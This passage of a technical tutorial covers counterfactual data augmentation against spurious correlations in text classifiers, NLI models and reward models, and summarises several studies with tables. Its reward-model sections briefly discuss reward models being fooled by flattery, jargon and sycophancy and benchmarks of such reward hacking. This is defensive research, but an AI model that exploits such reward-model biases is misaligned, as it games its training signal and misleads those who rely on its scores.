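People making label-flipping edits don't need to know what the spurious signals are, but they have to edit every part of the text that determines the label. If they leave the sizing advice unedited, the classifier learns to ignore it. Label-preserving edits don't have this problem, but they remove only the spurious signal someone chose. The remaining spurious signal gains weight, from 1/5 to 1/4, so a shop that removes praise should check whether the classifier now relies more on category.

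Label-flipping edits that change only some of the robust features can be worse than no augmentation. Let a be the share of the robust features' total strength that the edits cover, and suppose the robust and spurious features are equally strong overall. Joshi and He compare each classifier with the ideal one on test data where the spurious features are pure noise. The mean squared difference is 1/6 without augmentation and (1 − a)/(2(1 + a)) with incomplete edits, so augmentation increases the difference when a is below 1/2. Joshi and He put this threshold at (1 + √13)/6, about 0.77, but their stated assumptions lead to 1/2.

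All of this assumes that the edits are correct. If the pairs reflect only the most likely reading of a review, as with the sarcastic reviewers earlier, a model trained on them can still rely on the signal to some extent.

### Reviews edited by people

Divyansh Kaushik, Eduard Hovy and Zachary Lipton published the best-known label-flipping dataset in 2020. They took about 2,500 film reviews from IMDB and paid crowdworkers to reverse the sentiment of each one, changing only what was necessary. A simple classifier trained on the original reviews treated "horror" as one of the most negative words and "romance" as one of the most positive. The crowdworkers could reverse the sentiment of a horror film's review without changing the film's genre, so every review containing "horror" was paired with one that had the same word and the opposite label.

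Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals*, measured the effect on logistic regression, a simple linear classifier. Trained on 1,707 original reviews, it scored 81.6% on original test reviews and only 61.5% on human-edited ones. Adding the human edits to the training data raised its score on edited reviews to 86.9% and left its score on original reviews almost unchanged, at 81.8%. However, workers produced the edited training and test reviews in the same task, so tests on other sources are more informative.

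*Explaining the Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, a follow-up by Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020), also suggests why a classifier relies on features that don't cause the label. Suppose book buyers write more detail and more praise than other customers, but only detail earns votes. A linear classifier that measured detail perfectly would give praise no weight. If it measures detail with some error, praise helps it estimate the detail. With every coefficient and variance in their model set to 1, this error lowers the weight on detail from 1 to 0.6 and raises the weight on praise from 0 to 0.2. Kaushik and colleagues argue that a neural network trained on limited data represents the relevant features imperfectly, which has a similar effect.

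They also tested whether the words people edited carry the sentiment. A linear classifier (a support vector machine) trained on the original film reviews scored 87.8% on IMDB and 79.9% on Yelp. When they replaced the edited words in its training data with random words, accuracy fell by about 11 points on IMDB and 28.7 on Yelp. Replacing the other words instead lowered accuracy on IMDB by about 10 points but raised it on Yelp by 1.5. One would expect this if the edited words carry sentiment and many of the others reflect habits specific to film reviews. The pattern was weaker for BERT, which lost 13.6 points on Yelp even when they replaced only the other words.

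### Style transfer in place of human editors

Kaushik and colleagues then tested whether style transfer could replace the crowdworkers. They used four systems described earlier: *Toward Controlled Generation of Text*, *Delete, Retrieve, Generate*, its BERT-based successor, and the tagger and generator from *Politeness Transfer*. They used each system to reverse the sentiment of the film reviews and gave the rewrites the opposite label. They trained four kinds of classifier on each resulting dataset and tested them on Amazon reviews, tweets and Yelp reviews. For comparison, they also trained classifiers on 3,400 original reviews, and on 1,700 originals with their human-edited versions.

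These are the accuracies, in percent, for two of the four classifiers:

| Training data | Amazon: SVM | Amazon: BERT | Tweets: SVM | Tweets: BERT | Yelp: SVM | Yelp: BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original reviews only | 74.5 | 80.0 | 63.1 | 72.6 | 81.9 | 84.3 |
| With human edits | 79.3 | 83.3 | 66.8 | 82.8 | 85.6 | 86.6 |
| With Toward Controlled Generation | 66.4 | 78.4 | 60.9 | 79.2 | 77.4 | 84.7 |
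| With Delete, Retrieve, Generate | 62.9 | 61.8 | 57.6 | 62.7 | 67.8 | 77.1 |
| With its BERT-based successor | 64.0 | 77.2 | 59.4 | 72.5 | 69.4 | 84.5 |
| With Politeness Transfer | 74.3 | 71.3 | 62.8 | 79.3 | 81.3 | 78.8 |

Kaushik and colleagues write that classifiers trained with style transfer "often" did better on outside data than classifiers trained on the same amount of original data. In their printed results, this happened in only 8 of 48 comparisons: six on tweets, two on Yelp and none on Amazon. The two wins on Yelp were by 0.4 and 0.2 points. Four of the wins on tweets were against a recurrent network that scored 50.7% on a balanced test set, barely better than guessing. The other two wins on tweets, both for BERT, were substantial.

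Replacing half of the original reviews with transferred ones lowered accuracy by about 4 points on average over the 48 comparisons. Human edits did better than original data in all 12 comparisons, by 4.7 points on average.

This is strong evidence against using those four systems to reverse the labels of film reviews, but much weaker evidence about the shop's problem. The systems date from 2017 to 2020 and worked best on single sentences, so Kaushik and colleagues split each review into sentences, cut those longer than 30 tokens, and joined the rewrites. As a result, no system could use one part of a review to decide how to rewrite another.

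The harm from a failed edit also depends on the recipe. If a sentiment classifier's training data gains one rewrite per review and a third of the rewrites fail to reverse the sentiment, a sixth of the training set has the wrong label. In the shop's case, a rewrite that fails to change the sentiment is another copy of the review with the right label. At the same failure rate, the covariance between praise and helpfulness in the linear model would still fall by two-thirds. A rewrite that drops the sizing advice does harm the shop, but this experiment didn't test for that separately.

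### Edits that cover too little

Joshi and He used natural language inference to test their warning about incomplete edits. They sorted human edits into types, such as inserting a phrase or changing a quantifier, and trained RoBERTa on 700 originals plus 700 edits of one type. A model trained on insertions scored 79.3% on new insertions, compared with 74.9% for one trained on 1,400 ordinary examples. On edits involving negation, the insertion-trained model scored 55.0%, compared with 69.3% for the ordinary one. Training on broader phrase replacements transferred better, and mixing more types of edit improved accuracy on MNLI with the same number of examples.

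Collecting more edits of the same kind helped less. Human edits were better than ordinary examples only in sets of fewer than about 2,000, probably because the workers kept making similar changes. The benefit also depended on the model. On MNLI, BERT was negligibly more accurate with edits than without (60.2% vs. 59.7%), while RoBERTa was less accurate (70.0% vs. 73.8%).

Human edits can even strengthen a known shortcut. If editors rely on one easy way to change a label, the classifier can learn to predict the label from that edit. Negation words were more closely associated with "contradiction" in the edited data than in the originals. On examples where a negation word appears but the answer is *not* "contradiction", accuracy fell from 63.3% to 55.7%.

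#### Swapping words for their antonyms

Wang and Culotta automated label-flipping edits without a neural rewriter. They started with words that had large weights in a sentiment classifier. For each word, they looked for two training sentences with opposite labels that were nearly identical apart from that word, such as "Fantastic film" and "Terrible film". If they found a close enough match, they treated the word as a cause of the label. On IMDB, the method selected 32 words, and human annotators agreed with 27. The method then replaced each selected word with a dictionary antonym and reversed the label.

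The table gives the accuracy of logistic regression on original and human-edited test texts. The Kindle data consists of single sentences from book reviews.

| Added training data | IMDB, original | IMDB, edited | Kindle, original | Kindle, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.6% | 61.5% | 88.8% | 51.4% |
| Antonyms, words chosen automatically | 74.2% | 74.4% | 86.6% | 62.4% |
| Antonyms, words chosen by people from the whole vocabulary | 77.3% | 85.7% | 75.2% | 72.0% |
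| Human edits | 81.8% | 86.9% | Not available | Not available |

With fewer than 300 words chosen by people, the method almost matched human editing on the edited IMDB reviews. The classifier also relied less on misleading words. For example, "free" predicted a negative review in the Kindle data because people complained about free books, and its weight shrank from −1.41 to −0.92. The weight didn't shrink to zero, partly because the program can't edit a sentence that contains none of the selected words.

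Accuracy on original texts fell, by as much as 13.6 points on Kindle. As Wang and Culotta explain, spurious words still help on tests that resemble the training data. But human edits reduced the same kind of reliance on IMDB without any loss of accuracy, so clumsy substitutions probably caused much of the drop.

### Language models as editors

*CoBA* (Jin, Choi and colleagues, 2025) uses a large language model to make less mechanical edits. The system breaks a text into short statements, each with a subject, a predicate and an object. For example, "Their burger feels incredibly fresh" becomes (their burger, feels, incredibly fresh). Several classifiers then vote on which words matter most to the label. The language model rewrites the statements that contain those words so that the label reverses, and keeps statements whose words matter to only some of the classifiers. The system then shuffles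 or drops some of the unimportant statements, and the language model writes a new text from those that remain.

BERT trained on the resulting data scored 87.2% on human-edited film reviews, up from 52.3%, and 75.8% on human-edited inference examples, up from 70.2%. AutoCAD, an earlier automatic method, reached 86.1% and 75.6%. To measure performance on outside data, Jin and colleagues trained a model on IMDB and tested it on SST-2. Its AUROC, a score for which 50 is chance, rose from 63.2 to 83.2. But AugGPT, which generates varied text without trying to counter any spurious correlation, reached 83.0, so most of that gain may come from variety. The gap was larger on Yelp, where Jin and colleagues' method scored 74.0 and AugGPT scored 71.6.

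The vote is also a doubtful way to find spurious words, because if most of the classifiers learn to associate "horror" with bad reviews, the system will treat the word as essential to the label. The system also doesn't make minimal edits. In one example, a woman on a cellphone in front of the ocean became a man, and the plans she discussed that night became a conversation in a new car. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that breaking texts into statements loses information and may create new spurious patterns, and they did not extensively check the accuracy of the edits.

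Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, takes more care to keep one part of each example fixed. In SNLI, a dataset for natural language inference, a small model that saw only the hypothesis still predicted the label 61.6% of the time, when chance is about 33%. The phrase "nobody is" occurred 1,784 times in hypotheses, always with the label "contradiction". The method leaves such hypotheses alone and edits the premise instead:

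1. **Find the phrases.** A statistic picks two-word phrases that are strongly associated with one label.
2. **Edit the premise.** GPT-5-mini makes a small change to the premise so that the same hypothesis gets a different label.
3. **Check the result.** GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash both have to approve the edit.
4. **Mix in ordinary data.** Each pass through the training set uses 14,631 originals, their 14,631 edited versions and a fresh random sample of 29,262 ordinary examples.

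After editing, "nobody is" occurred equally often with two opposite labels in the validation set. The model got both versions right in 81.0% of pairs, up from 63.5%. Training on the pairs together with ordinary examples lowered accuracy on ordinary examples only from 89.4% to 88.4%, whereas training on the pairs alone lowered it to 84.1%. The shop should likewise keep ordinary reviews in its training data, although those reviews still contain the original correlation.

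Edited examples are never neutral, because the edits turn entailments into contradictions, contradictions into entailments, and neutral examples into one or the other. If GPT-5-mini's premises have a recognisable style, a model can use that style to rule out the neutral label. This shortcut would also improve the model's score on the validation pairs, which come from the same process, so validation would not reveal the problem. Román Jaimes tested a model given only the hypothesis, but not one given only the premise.

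### Reward models

A reward model learns from pairs of responses in which people preferred the chosen response to the rejected one. To reduce the model's bias toward jargon, a rewriter can add jargon to the rejected response and keep the preference label unchanged. However, this edit is one-sided because it adds jargon only to rejected responses.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, 2025) trained reward models on generated pairs for five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. GPT-4o added the feature to rejected responses, but only in pairs where neither response already had it. For testing, the team used RATE's double rewriting and asked people to judge 100 pairs per feature. The reward models disagreed with the majority of people on 39.4% of pairs before training and 32.5% after. Their overall score on RewardBench, a general test of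 reward models, barely changed.

Training reduced disagreement by 22.8 points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but increased it from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the increases to overcorrection. Before training, the models already preferred lists about as often as people did, and flattery less often.

One-sided edits can overcorrect. In a sample of the original training data, when only one response used a list, people chose that response 65.5% of the time. In 1,000 such pairs, the list would win 655 and lose 345. Adding 310 pairs in which the list loses would balance the counts. Adding 1,000 instead would leave the list winning only 33% of the time, so a model could learn that lists are bad rather than irrelevant. If people do find some lists easier to read, both conclusions are wrong.

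#### Finding the bias first

In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to propose the features by explaining why a reward model prefers one response to another. They tested each explanation by adding the behaviour it described to the lower-scoring response and removing it from the higher-scoring one. Between 38% and 48% of explanations passed both tests. From 50 response pairs scored by one reward model, they derived six suspected biases, including padding, polished language and repeating details the user had given.

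GPT-4o then added these behaviours to rejected responses, and a filter removed pairs in which the chosen response was no longer better. A comparison model was trained on the same number of ordinary preference pairs to separate the effect of the edits from that of more training. The first three columns give accuracy on RewardHackBench, which tests whether superficial tricks fool a reward model, and the last two give accuracy on JudgeBiasBench, another bias test.

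| Reward model | Before | Ordinary pairs | Edited pairs | JudgeBiasBench: ordinary pairs | JudgeBiasBench: edited pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 70.2% | 74.8% | 77.8% | 65.1% | 70.4% |
| RM-Mistral | 70.2% | 76.2% | 78.7% | 70.1% | 74.5% |
| Skywork | 76.9% | 77.6% | 78.0% | 76.4% | 76.6% |

More than half of the improvement on RewardHackBench came from extra training of any kind. The edits themselves added 3.1, 2.5 and 0.4 points. On JudgeBiasBench, they added more for the two weaker models and almost nothing for Skywork. Accuracy on JudgeBench, a test of general ability, changed by less than 2 points in every case.

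Some edits also change more than style. In an example about a model's expected accuracy, the rewrite for "quantified uncertainty" adds a confidence level of "roughly 80–90%" that nothing in the question supports. Penalising that response is reasonable, but it doesn't teach a reward model to ignore tone.

Other work changes how the reward model is trained instead of adding rewritten pairs, and tests the model by planting a bias whose effect is known. In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025), an ordinary reward model trained on data with planted sycophancy had a worst-case accuracy of 47%, compared with 49% for random scores. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) adds a sycophantic phrase to part of a preference dataset, then tests models on responses that are flattering but wrong. The shop could test its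 whole augmentation process the same way by adding a harmless phrase to most of its helpful reviews, running the process, and checking that the phrase no longer affects the score.

### When the rewriter leaves a trace

A rewriter's habits can become a new spurious signal. GPT-4o nearly always fixes typos, for example, so tidy spelling may reveal which texts it rewrote. In both reward-model studies, every rewritten response is a rejected one, so a model could learn to penalise GPT-4o's style instead of jargon. Such a penalty probably doesn't explain Bharadwaj and colleagues' improvements, because their test compares two rewritten responses and the penalty would largely cancel. For the same reason, their test wouldn't detect it.

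Label-preserving edits can hide a less obvious problem. Suppose 70% of the shop's positive reviews are helpful and 30% of its negative ones are, and the collections are the same size. The shop reverses the sentiment of every review and keeps the label. The table gives the share of helpful reviews in each group:

| Training texts | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Originals | 70% | 30% |
| Rewrites | 30% | 70% |
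| Both together | 50% | 50% |

Across originals and rewrites together, sentiment no longer predicts helpfulness. But a neural network that distinguishes rewrites from originals can learn to associate praise with helpfulness in originals and with unhelpfulness in rewrites. New customer reviews aren't rewritten, so the classifier would treat them as originals and favour praise as before. This problem won't show up in the earlier linear model, which can't treat originals and rewrites differently.

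Several checks can detect a trace that matters:

1. **Try to recognise the rewrites.** Train a separate classifier to tell originals from rewrites. If it does no better than chance on new texts, there is probably no strong trace to exploit.
2. **Compare the labels.** Filtering can make the trace itself predict the label. Suppose 500 unhelpful reviews are short and 500 helpful ones are long, and the filter keeps 90% of the short rewrites and 50% of the long ones. Then 450 of the 700 surviving rewrites, or 64%, are unhelpful.
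3. **Hide part of the input.** If a model that sees only the premise can predict the label in Román Jaimes's data, the edits have probably introduced a shortcut.
4. **Test on human-edited pairs.** Suppose that after retraining, sentiment moves the helpfulness score by 0.02 in machine-written pairs but by 0.25 in pairs edited by hand. The classifier has then probably learned to ignore sentiment only when it recognises the rewriter.
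5. **Rewrite without changing the signal.** If the gap in score between an original and its double rewrite, as in RATE, grows after training, the model has started to respond to the trace.

The best way to keep the model from relying on traces left by the rewriter is to rewrite both sides of each pair. For each positive review, the shop would train on a negative rewrite and on a second rewrite that turns the negative one positive again, both with the original label. It would do the reverse for negative reviews. Every text in these pairs has been through the rewriter, and half of the texts with each sentiment are helpful, so neither sentiment nor the rewriter's traces predict the label. If some rewrites fail a check, the shop should drop the whole pair and weight the remaining pairs to restore the original mix of labels.

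The shop still needs ordinary reviews so that the classifier learns from the kind of text its customers write. Adding them unchanged would bring back the imbalance in the first row of the table. The shop should weight them, as it did to balance sentiment and category, so that helpful reviews make up the same share of each sentiment.

For a reward model, the rewriter should produce some pairs in which the chosen response has the jargon and others in which the rejected one does. The two kinds should be equally common if the aim is to make jargon irrelevant. A filter must also confirm that the chosen response is still better after rewriting, since jargon can make an answer harder to understand.

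Rewriting both sides of a pair doesn't correct changes that always accompany the signal. If positive rewrites tend to lose the sizing advice, the classifier is trained to treat a review with advice and one without it as equally helpful, so it would learn to ignore the advice along with the praise. Retrained classifiers therefore also need a test on pairs that differ only in sizing advice, where the score should change.
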